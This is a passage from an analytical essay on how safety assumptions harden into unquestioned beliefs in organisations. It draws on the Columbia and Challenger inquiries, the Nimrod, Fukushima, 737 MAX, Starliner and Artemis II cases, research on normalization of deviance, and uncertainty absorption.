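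Foam loss did not fit any of these definitions. Engineers did not understand why the foam came off, and cameras had recorded it on most flights, so it was likely to recur. But the labels still ended discussion. Once foam damage was classified as in-family, people could check whether a new strike resembled earlier ones and stop asking why the tank shed foam, or what would happen if a piece hit a weaker part of the orbiter. Once it was classified as an accepted risk, they could stop asking how large the risk was. NASA had a process for revising a hazard analysis when a design changed, but none for revising it after an anomaly, so the analysis behind the label stayed the same even when more foam came off.

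People also confused the labels with one another. In June 1992, on STS-50, foam from the ramp left a gouge 9 inches long and half an inch deep in Columbia's tiles, the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. The office that coordinated the shuttle's parts closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". The tank's project office closed its own anomaly by saying foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". An accepted risk is still a danger, so the two decisions contradicted each other, but both allowed the shuttle to keep flying.

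### STS-112 and the case for flying on

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis launched on STS-112, a piece of foam from the left ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches struck one of the boosters and left a dent 3 inches deep in its insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every other ramp loss it had noticed. The programme's control board, chaired by shuttle manager Ron Dittemore, instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy.

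The next launch could go ahead before an action was completed. The tank project's answer was due on 5 December, but STS-113 was scheduled to launch on 10 November. The deadline was later moved to after Columbia's flight.

At the readiness review for STS-113 on 31 October, tank project manager Jerry Smelser presented the case for flying. He stated in two slides that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue in 112 flights, that experienced workers had applied the foam, and that the ramp's design had not changed, although it had. He also described the probability of a loss as "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The Board pointed out that he could equally well have said that foam was just as likely to come off as before.

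The record of 112 flights was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. Only flights where the ramp lost foam could test whether such a loss was harmless, and the slides listed three. If each loss had a 1 in 10 chance of destroying the orbiter, all three would still be harmless 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), and all six losses now known to have occurred before Columbia's last flight would be harmless about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

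The safety office at NASA headquarters estimated a 1 per cent chance that foam would come off the same area on the next flight. Its calculation left out the earlier known foam losses and treated the two ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one do so. The Board put the chance at about 10 per cent per flight.

Reviewers, including NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, challenged Smelser's wording and changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". One engineering manager later recalled that the tank team had been "severely wire brushed" over the original phrase. But STS-113 flew without any change to the tank. The rules did not require anyone to discuss an open action at the next readiness review, and the documents for Columbia's review do not mention the foam loss on STS-112.

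Managers had reasons to want STS-113 to fly on time. It was due to bring home a space station crew before they exceeded a 180-day limit in orbit, and NASA had promised to launch a station module called Node 2 by 19 February 2004. Headquarters sent out a screen saver that counted down to that date. In its formal finding, the Board said only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions, including the one about STS-112.

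### A model built for small debris

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. The next day, photo analysts saw that a large piece of debris had hit the left wing. The contractor that ran shuttle operations classified the strike as "out-of-family", and engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team. That afternoon, before any analysis had begun, senior managers decided the work could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through it anyway and estimated that the debris had been travelling at about 750 feet per second (820 kilometres per hour). The Board later found their estimates remarkably accurate.

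To predict the damage to the tiles they used Crater, a formula that engineers had adapted from one for micrometeoroid impacts:

depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

Here L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, ρ₁ is its density, and V is its speed into the tile. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ₂ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from experiments. Doubling both the length and diameter of the debris doubles the predicted depth, whether or not anyone has tested debris of that size.

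The largest pieces in those experiments had a volume of 3 cubic inches. One of the team's two size estimates, 20 by 16 by 6 inches, gives a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. The Board's best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. The debris's speed and density were within the formula's limits, but it was three times as thick as the formula allowed. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed they could hit the orbiter. Engineers therefore assessed the strike with a tool that relied on an assumption the strike had already disproved.

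The Crater formula predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this partly because the formula took no account of the denser layer at the bottom of each tile, which was a valid but limited reason. They also regarded the formula as "conservative" because it had predicted more damage than occurred in tests with small debris. That was true only for small debris, but they had come to use the word without that qualification. The analyst who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but he did not consult Boeing's more experienced specialists in California.

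The front edge of the wing was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite. The team assessed these panels with a similar formula, based on tests with small cylinders of ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees. The one modelled path that led to a panel had an impact angle of 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that a panel would survive a foam strike at up to 21 degrees. Some of them were uncomfortable with this judgment, but the team made no further calculation for the panels.

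### Requests for pictures

The engineers knew that images of the wing in orbit would reduce their uncertainty, and military telescopes or satellites might be able to take them. NASA had inspected a damaged orbiter during a mission before. In December 1988, after debris from a booster hit Atlantis on STS-27R, Mission Control asked the crew to examine the tiles with a camera on the shuttle's robot arm. The commander, Robert Gibson, said the orbiter looked as if it had been "blasted by a shotgun". A tile was missing, and he thought hot gas might have burned through if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to lie underneath. Columbia carried no robot arm on its last flight, but the crew could have inspected the wing on a spacewalk.

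NASA and contractor staff made three requests for pictures. Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked a shuttle manager on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager telephoned another NASA manager on behalf of employees on the Debris Assessment Team. Later that day, Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team, e-mailed his own engineering division to ask whether it could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

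The first two requests for pictures led managers to contact the Defense Department. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They said they had none, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had not asked the Debris Assessment Team, even though it was analysing the strike, and she later said she had not known that the team wanted pictures.

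Rocha's team learned that pictures would need a "mandatory" justification. When the Board later asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. To get the pictures they needed to assess the damage, they first had to show that the damage was bad. The Board found that managers required engineers "to prove that the debris strike created a safety-of-flight issue", when normally someone would have had to prove that the orbiter was safe. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", but printed it out and showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

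Managers also assumed that little could be done about any damage, which made the pictures seem pointless. Ham told the management team on 21 January that "there is not much we can do about it", and others said the same. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers believed this without having studied it. After the accident, the Board had NASA examine a rescue by Atlantis and a repair in orbit, and thought these options might have allowed the crew to return safely.

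### A conclusion that outlived its reasons

On 21 January Ham reread the slides from the review that had cleared STS-113 to fly and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She had attended that review without objecting. She was now mostly concerned about the next mission, STS-114, which would need a good argument for flying with foam loss. She does not seem to have concluded that a bad argument meant Columbia might be in danger.

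The next morning she asked two managers whether NASA could say that foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Lambert Austin, who led the office that coordinated the shuttle's parts, answered "NO" and explained that foam could cause the loss of a critical part of the orbiter. He named the wing's carbon panels among the most critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom managers trusted, wrote that a large enough piece hitting one of 200 to 400 tile locations could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, but he expected only a gouge like those on earlier flights.

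These managers and their advisers therefore knew, and wrote down, that foam could destroy an orbiter. They believed this piece had not done so, based on earlier strikes and the opinion of Schomburg, who was not an expert on the carbon panels. This belief was narrower than "foam is harmless", and it was a reasonable guess if the strike resembled earlier ones. But it did not justify refusing a picture that could have shown whether the strike resembled them.

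### From the briefing to the minutes

The Debris Assessment Team presented its results on the morning of 24 January. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. An hour later Don McCormack, the manager who had received the briefing, summarized it to Ham's team from memory and without the charts. The Board's records show how the message changed:

| Record | What it contained |
|---|---|
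| Engineers' briefing, 7 a.m. | Five damage scenarios and a sixth unfinished; great uncertainty about where the debris hit; Crater used hundreds of times beyond its test sizes; no safety-of-flight issue shown |
| McCormack's summary, after 8 a.m. | "A lot of uncertainty" about size, place and angle; one case unfinished; possibly serious tile damage but no burn-through; Crater described as the "official evaluation tool" |
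| Ham's restatement at the same meeting | No burn-through, so only a maintenance issue |
| Engineering support log, 8:59 a.m. | No safety-of-flight issue; tile repairs likely |
| Official minutes of the meeting | No mention of the debris strike |

McCormack mentioned uncertainty but left out the engineers' warning that they had used Crater far outside its range. The managers could have asked about the uncertainty, but nobody asked a technical question. Before he spoke, the meeting had already heard that Mission Control had told the crew there were "no concerns". Mission Control had told the crew that the strike was "not even worth mentioning", except that a reporter might bring it up.

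The engineers' confidence also grew. On 26 January Rocha spoke to two Boeing analysts about the unfinished analysis of damage near the landing gear door, and then reported that it showed no safety-of-flight issue. The next day he and other engineers told a manager that they agreed with this conclusion. Most still wanted pictures, but had given up trying to show that they met the "mandatory" requirement.

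### What the foam could do

In July 2003, engineers at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas fired a block of foam at a carbon panel from a shuttle wing, at close to the speed of the strike on Columbia. The foam made a hole about 16 inches (40 centimetres) across. Many people at NASA had thought that foam could not break such a panel.

A simple calculation makes the result less surprising. A 1,200-cubic-inch block of this foam weighs about 1.7 pounds (0.76 kilograms). At 750 feet per second, it has about 14,600 foot-pounds (20,000 joules) of kinetic energy, more than two million times the 0.006 foot-pounds in the original specification. NASA could have run the experiment years earlier, because it required no knowledge that only the accident could provide.

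### How far Columbia repeated Challenger

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that several practices from the time of Challenger had returned to NASA by 2003, including inadequate concern about departures from expected performance, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure. It also quoted Feynman's objection that officials had treated successful flights with damaged seals as evidence of safety, and called the parallel with foam "striking".

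In 1999 an independent team warned NASA that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk. According to the Board, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people since 1996. NASA had not used its own past accidents in this way to train new engineers or future managers.

The Board adopted Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to describe the history of foam strikes. Vaughan testified to the Board and then worked with its staff on the report, so its agreement with her does not independently confirm her account. The e-mails, logs and transcripts are better evidence, because people produced them without her theory in mind. They support the sequence in which NASA flew, found damage, accepted it and flew again, but they do not show how often that sequence ends harmlessly. Foam was one of 5,396 hazards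 tracked on NASA's list of critical items in 2003, and the Board studied it so closely because it had destroyed an orbiter.

The two cases also differ in what they can show about how assumptions harden into beliefs. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger, and their managers overruled them. The engineers working on Columbia asked for more information and eventually agreed that the orbiter could return safely. A rule that managers must obey an engineer's "no" might have saved Challenger, but it would not have applied to Columbia's last flight.

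Before the Challenger accident, the O-rings were a recognized danger, and Thiokol was already working on a new design. By 2002, foam was considered much less dangerous. It had caused damage at a fairly steady rate for two decades, with no sudden worsening like that of the O-ring damage after the cold launch of January 1985. Different offices were also responsible for the tank, which shed the foam, and the orbiter, which the foam damaged. One office could vent the foam and the other could repair the tiles without either finding out what a large piece would do to the wing.

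Finally, Challenger's managers could have removed the immediate danger before launch by waiting for warmer weather, whereas Columbia had already been hit when its managers began to discuss the foam. Columbia's managers thought there was no remedy, but they had more than two weeks to investigate, while Thiokol's engineers had one evening to make their case against launching Challenger.

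## What inquiries in aviation, nuclear power and recent spaceflight add

NASA's engineers repeatedly saw eroded seals before the Challenger accident and missing foam before the Columbia accident. In other industries, assumptions have become unquestioned beliefs without such repeated, visible damage. Inquiries have traced how people came to believe that an old British military aircraft was safe, that a severe accident could not happen at a Japanese nuclear plant, and that airline pilots would respond to a certain fault within four seconds.

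### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated how the RAF and its contractors had looked after the fleet. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably caught fire on a hot-air duct.

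Eighteen months before the fire, the contractor BAE Systems finished a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe for a given use. This one took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, called it "riddled with errors" and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The executive summary of his report, reposted as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a "tickbox" exercise that left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified".

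Thirty years of flying is much better evidence than 24 shuttle flights, but the aircraft changed during those years. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, by the consultancy Risktec, dates the design flaws behind the fire to 1969, 1979 and 1989. When BAE finished the safety case in 2005, the fleet had flown with all of them for at most 16 years, so nearly half of the 30-year record could not show whether the combination was dangerous.

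Risktec also mentions earlier incidents that should have been a "wake up call". Other contrary evidence may have gone unnoticed because nobody was collecting it. In the chapter reproduced as UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, Haddon-Cave found that nobody had monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed past duct failures.

BAE could have reopened the assumption while compiling the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence could have done so when it received the work. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the ministry accepted BAE's work with little challenge, and neither the ministry nor QinetiQ, its outside adviser, asked the questions it should have. Unlike the roof in the earlier example, the Nimrod did get a kind of survey, but the people responsible for the survey thought they already knew the answer, and the ministry ended up with a thick document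 supporting a belief that nobody had properly tested.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave judged a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He already knew where the fire had started, which made the hazard easier to pick out, but a hazard analysis is meant to find dangers like fuel close to a very hot duct.

### The accident that was "simply unthinkable"

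On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and cut off the power for cooling its reactors. Three melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said a major factor in the accident was a widespread assumption that Japan's plants were safe.

In its 2015 report on Fukushima, the IAEA said that an accident on this scale had been "simply unthinkable" in Japan. The plants' operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it (NucNet, *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report*). In slides about the report, the IAEA (2016) wrote that everyone involved had "shared and mutually reinforced this belief".

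When organizations rely on each other's judgment, a belief can look better supported than it is. A ministry may trust a plant because the regulator approved it. If the regulator relied on the operator's calculations, and the operator then takes the approval as confirmation, the agreement of all three rests on the operator's calculations alone.

Public assurances made this harder to correct because they limited what a company could plan for. A company that has told a plant's neighbours that a severe accident cannot happen will find it awkward to rehearse one with them or to build a higher sea wall, since either step suggests that the assurance was wrong.

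The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had specific evidence against the assumption. It had been planning for a tsunami of no more than 5.7 metres, but in 2008 its engineers calculated that a large earthquake off the coast could produce one of up to 15.7 metres. The calculation relied on a disputed view of where such an earthquake could occur, so managers asked outside engineers to study the question and left the defences as they were. The 2011 tsunami reached about 15 metres at the site.

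TEPCO's request for a study was a reasonable response to a disputed result, but the company could also have waterproofed or moved some of its backup generators while it waited. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), could have required this.

Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up its own inquiry, which published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* in 2012. Its ten members held 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, they described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

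This account is harsher than the IAEA's. People can protect a position because it suits them without believing it, and some people at TEPCO plainly had reason to doubt. Each account could be true of different people. A promise to the public gives an organization another reason to press members who have doubts to go along with the shared view.

### Four seconds for the pilots of the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It did so in error on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots could not overcome it, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

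Boeing had assumed that a pilot would respond to such a fault in about four seconds. Federal guidelines assume the same response time, according to a congressional report quoted by Business Jet Traveler. Boeing's engineers used assumptions about pilots in their hazard assessments, which rate how dangerous each possible failure would be. If pilots are expected to correct a failure quickly, it gets a milder rating and the design needs less protection against it.

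The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this step in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), while the accident investigations were still under way. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". (The Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, certifies American aircraft.) The pilots had faced several alarms at once. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) explains that the FAA's guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear directions on how to allow for multiple alerts. Four seconds may be realistic for a pilot dealing with a single obvious fault, but the assumption was not limited to that case.

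Boeing had evidence of the problem years before the crashes. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, and judged the condition "catastrophic". CBS News reports that the result appeared in six internal documents over several years, but that Boeing never told the FAA or its customers. These details come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Its partisan authorship is a reason for some caution about its judgments of blame, but Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

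One pilot's slow response does not prove much about pilots in general, but it should have made Boeing's engineers less confident that pilots would respond in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that they had been 90 per cent sure that 95 in 100 pilots would respond in time, and that the alternative was only 60 in 100. A slow response would then be eight times as likely under the alternative (40 per cent against 5), and by Bayes' rule the engineers' confidence should have fallen to about 53 per cent. Boeing could then have tested more pilots in the simulator, which would have cost little compared with redesigning an aircraft in service. Boeing changed neither the design nor the training as a result of the slow response, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

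Several people could have reopened the question. Four of Boeing's "authorized representatives", employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, knew about the ten-second result. The committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency, according to passages quoted by AirInsight. No rule required Boeing to disclose the result. The chief engineer of the 737 MAX project told investigators that he had approved an important change to MCAS without knowing of the test pilot's warning. The FAA could have asked how Boeing had checked the four-second figure, but it matched the agency's own guidelines, so the agency had little reason to ask.

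### Starliner's crewed test flight

On 5 June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took off with the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams for a test flight planned to last 8 to 14 days. Its propulsion system malfunctioned on the way to the International Space Station, and the capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. It reached the station, but the astronauts had to stay in space for nine months.

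NASA's investigators finished their report on Starliner's crewed flight test in November 2025, and the agency released the document of more than 300 pages on 19 February 2026, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. NASA classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) notes that the Challenger and Columbia accidents are in the same category. The investigation produced 61 recommendations (Grush, Johnsson and Pashankar, 2026), and NASA said it would not fly astronauts on Starliner again until all the technical problems had been solved.

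The Starliner flight was a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but, partly by luck, did not. After early foam strikes on the shuttle, NASA took each safe landing as a reason for confidence. After the Starliner flight, the agency investigated the danger as seriously as if the astronauts had died.

NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, also accepted some of the blame. In a statement quoted in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026), he said, "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space." The capsule had already had problems on its uncrewed flights. But accepting a spacecraft with known problems can be a deliberate risk, and it is evidence that an assumption hardened into a belief only if people came to think the problems were under control. Starliner is therefore a weaker example than the 737 MAX, where one can name the assumption and the test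 that contradicted it.

### Flying Artemis II after the damage on Artemis I

NASA's Orion capsule, built to carry astronauts to the Moon and back, has a heat shield about 16.5 feet (5 metres) wide. Its material, Avcoat, contains silica fibres and slowly chars away during re-entry, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. After the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, engineers found that the Avcoat had not worn away as they had predicted. Pieces of the charred layer had broken off, which NASA calls "char loss", although NASA said a good deal of Avcoat remained.

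The next flight, Artemis II, was to carry four people. In May 2024 NASA's Office of Inspector General reported in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* that engineers were considering either a modified shield or a different path through the atmosphere. That December NASA announced that it would keep the shield and change the path. Its engineers had concluded that gas formed inside the Avcoat faster than it could escape, and that the pressure cracked the charred layer. On Artemis I the capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and come down again, which gave the gas time to build up. A shorter route between entry and splashdown was meant to prevent that buildup.

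NASA was again planning to fly people with a part that had not behaved as expected, and replacing the heat shield would have meant a long delay because it was already on the Artemis II capsule. NASA had come to accept O-ring erosion in the same circumstances. Its reasoning was better this time, however. It spent two years looking for the cause of the char loss, rather than treating the capsule's safe return as proof that the loss was harmless, and changed the conditions of the next flight accordingly. Its explanation also implied that the new path would cause much less char loss, which the flight could have disproved.

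The plan's main weakness was that the first full test of this prediction had a crew on board. An uncrewed flight would have been safer, though expensive and slow. Before the launch, people disagreed publicly, and reasonably, about whether the ground tests and calculations were good enough to skip an uncrewed flight.

Artemis II splashed down on 10 April 2026. After a first review, NASA said its heat shield had "performed as expected, with no unusual conditions identified", as quoted in Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2's Heat Shield Hold Up?*. NASA reported minimal char loss and planned to examine the shield further at the Kennedy Space Center. Orion's programme manager, Howard Hu, announced a 30-day inspection that would end in a report, according to WRTV's *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online*.

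The condition of the shield is better evidence for NASA's explanation than the safe landing, since Artemis I had also landed safely. To use invented figures, light char loss might have a 90 per cent chance if the explanation was right and a 20 per cent chance if it was wrong. Seeing it would then multiply the odds that the explanation is right by 4.5. A safe landing might have a 99.9 per cent chance if the explanation was right and a 97 per cent chance if it was wrong, so seeing one would multiply the odds by only 1.03. Engineers who began 80 per cent sure of the explanation would be about 95 per cent sure after inspecting the shield, but still about 80 per cent sure if they had only watched the landing.

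The good result does not prove that NASA was right to launch, because people can take too large a risk and still be lucky. The result also covers only one return along one path. If a later planning document says that Orion's heat shield is proven for returns from the Moon without naming the path, it will have dropped the qualifier, as the roof team's table did.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

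Apart from Artemis II, all these inquiries began after something had gone badly wrong, which affects what investigators notice. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how a historical event had turned out. They rated that outcome as more likely than did people who had not been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. An investigator who reads old memos about a part that later failed has the same difficulty setting aside the known outcome.

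*Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* (2024), an article on patient safety, calls it a seemingly universal truth that people identify early warning signals after major accidents. They could probably find some after almost any accident, because large organizations produce warnings all the time. Boeing's ten-second result appeared in six documents, but its importance at the time also depended on how many other alarming results engineers had to handle. Most of those would have led to no accident, and no committee has had a reason to count them.

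The choice of cases creates a similar problem, because inquiries into accidents do not show how common hardened assumptions are across an industry. Suppose an industry relies on 1,000 old assumptions and has three accidents, and investigators find a hardened assumption behind each one. If 300 of the 1,000 had hardened and hardening made no difference to safety, the chance of this result would be about 3 per cent (0.3³ ≈ 0.027), so it would be good evidence that hardening is dangerous. But if 950 had hardened, the chance would be about 86 per cent (0.95³ ≈ 0.86), and the result would be almost worthless as evidence.

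*Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* (2026) makes the same point about hospitals. When investigators find that staff departed from a procedure before a patient was harmed, they should check how often staff do so on ordinary days. Otherwise they may blame an individual for something the whole hospital does routinely. The article proposes using long runs of electronic medical records to check this. Engineering organizations could similarly draw a random sample of old assumptions, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and check how many had lost their qualifiers and how many were false.

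A single well-documented case shows that a process can happen. The records of the 737 MAX, for example, show that a company can keep using an assumption for years while it has a contrary test result in its files.

### A review of 33 papers

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, reviewed research that applies Vaughan's idea to dangerous industries. They searched four databases in February 2021 and found 147 papers. They kept 33 after excluding papers that were unavailable, unclear or off topic, and four that discussed only the shuttle disasters. Fourteen of the 33 were about healthcare, nine were about chemicals, oil, nuclear power and similar industries, and ten were about other fields such as rail, aviation and firefighting.

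Sedlar read each paper, marked the passages about normalization of deviance and gave them 25 codes, which the team combined into seven themes. Four were features of organizations: production pressure, leadership, culture, and the design of procedures and workplaces. The other three were a growing tolerance of risk, a lack of bad consequences, and how an organization responds to early signs of trouble. The team arranged the themes in a cycle in which people depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, the risk comes to seem smaller, and they depart further, unless somebody responds to a warning in time.

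Some themes were more common in certain industries. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Tolerance of risk appeared in only 3 of those, but in 8 of the 9 papers on chemicals, oil and nuclear power. These differences may reflect what researchers in each field choose to write about as much as what happens at work.

The cycle matches the shuttle histories well, but Sedlar and colleagues call their framework preliminary and untested, and point out that only one person did the coding. They did not grade the quality of the papers, because most were conceptual articles or case studies for which the usual criteria make little sense. Of the 33 papers, 21 relied on secondary data. Many also start from Vaughan's account, so their agreement with it is not independent support.

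The review also uses the term more broadly than Vaughan, who applied it to managers who were following the rules. Many of the papers are about people who break rules to save time, such as clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient has fully woken from an anaesthetic. Those clinicians may know the rule and its purpose. Such a shortcut can become a habit without anyone forming a false belief, so evidence about it may not apply to hardened assumptions.

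In a study described in the review, Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley looked beyond a single failed part and counted the anomalies reported on shuttle missions before and after each of the two disasters. Early missions had far more reports than those shortly before the accidents. The team thought this was probably because staff had grown used to the anomalies, not because engineers had fixed them. Fewer reports could also mean that the shuttle was improving, so interpreting the count requires a separate measure of how many faults remained.

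Sedlar and colleagues recommend experiments with invented scenarios, in which researchers change one factor at a time and see how people judge the risk. Researchers could, for example, describe the same fault to two groups of engineers and tell only one group that it had occurred ten times before without causing harm.

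## Theories of how doubt drops out as information moves through an organization

Normalization of deviance explains how people come to accept damage they can see, but it explains less well how a doubt an engineer has stated fails to reach the person who decides. During Columbia's last flight, for example, the engineers' uncertainty about the debris strike had disappeared from the support log within two hours of their briefing. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy describes the conditions in which such doubts can be lost. Researchers studying offices, laboratories, missile programmes and chemical plants have proposed more specific mechanisms.

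### Uncertainty absorption

People absorb uncertainty when they draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on only the conclusion. James March and Herbert Simon introduced the term "uncertainty absorption" in their 1958 book *Organizations*. In one of their examples, clerks edit and combine the answers on survey questionnaires until only a printed table is left.

Suppose an inspector takes 40 readings along a weld in a pressure vessel. Three look odd, and she decides that the probe probably slipped. She reports "weld sound" to her supervisor, who combines this with a dozen similar reports and tells the project manager that the vessel is ready. The manager cannot check the claim, because the readings are still in the inspector's notebook, so he has to judge it by how much he trusts the supervisor. Asking the supervisor would not help much, since the supervisor never saw the odd readings.

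March and Simon concluded that whoever observes something first-hand and summarizes it has power, whatever their rank, because the summary supplies the facts from which everyone else reasons. They expected people to summarize more heavily, and closer to the source, when the evidence is complicated and the organization lacks words for it. NASA engineers could call a foam strike "in-family" or "out-of-family", but they had no label for a result from a formula used at hundreds of times the size anyone had tested.

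They also expected organizations to adopt official figures wherever departments have to work together. If a factory's planners and buyers each used their own forecast of next year's orders, the factory might schedule goods that nobody had bought parts for. A shared forecast avoids that, and staff use it because it is official, whether or not they think it is right. This is acceptance in Cohen's sense, and it is sensible when they adopt the forecast.

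The case for absorbing uncertainty is strong. March and Simon started from the limits on how much anyone can take in, and Rousseau and Starbuck, in *The Challenges of March and Simon's Organizations*, credit March and Simon's book with a pioneering role in studying how such "boundedly rational" people think. A launch review that spent ten minutes on each of the 5,396 hazards on NASA's list of critical items would have taken about 900 hours, or more than 110 eight-hour days. A manager who received every doubt about every hazard would also have struggled to find the one about foam. The inspector knows more about welds than the manager does, so her judgment of three odd readings is probably better than his.

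An organization that passed on every doubt could not act, so people have to choose which doubts to pass on. A doubt matters if it could change the reader's decision, but the sender often cannot know what decision the reader will face. The lead engineer for the factory roof could not foresee that somebody would want a heavier cooling unit two years later. The missing survey would have made no difference if the new unit had been much lighter.

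### How likely steps lead to an unlikely conclusion

Absorbing uncertainty once may do little harm, but the effect compounds when each conclusion becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose an argument needs five independent premises, each 80 per cent likely. The chance that all five are true is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Suppose five analysts each handle one premise of an argument. The first finds hers 80 per cent likely and reports it as "likely". The second takes that premise as given, adds his own and again reports "likely", and the other three do the same. The chance that the whole argument holds falls from 80 per cent to 64, 51, 41 and finally 33, but the last analyst still reports "likely", even though each analyst has described their own step correctly. For the whole argument to be 80 per cent likely, each premise would have to be about 96 per cent likely.

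If the five premises tend to be true or false together, perhaps because they all depend on the same fact, the chance that all of them hold could be as high as 80 per cent. But an analyst who takes the earlier steps as given is usually estimating how likely her premise is if they are true, and it is correct to multiply such estimates even when the premises are connected. The conclusion may also be true for some other reason, so its probability may be higher than the 33 per cent chance that this argument for it holds.

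In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee described how American intelligence agencies had assessed Iraq's weapons before the invasion. The agencies spent about three weeks on a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, and finished it in October 2002. They stated in it that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but teams that searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles.

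The committee used "layering" to mean building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, without much new evidence. In the Estimate, analysts put Iraq's stock of chemical agents at up to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the previous year. They based this largely on a judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment was based largely on the presence of a particular tanker truck, a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity, and readers of the Estimate had no way of knowing how much of it depended on this evidence.

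The analysts' claim that Iraq's biological weapons programme had grown since before the 1991 Gulf War had a similar weakness. It rested mainly on reports of mobile production vans, most of them from a single source whom American agencies could not question directly. The committee accepted layering, since analysts have to connect pieces of evidence, but objected that these analysts had not carried the doubt about earlier judgments into later ones. It even thought it reasonable, given Iraq's past conduct, to suspect that the country had kept some weapons, but the analysts were wrong to present their suspicions as established fact.

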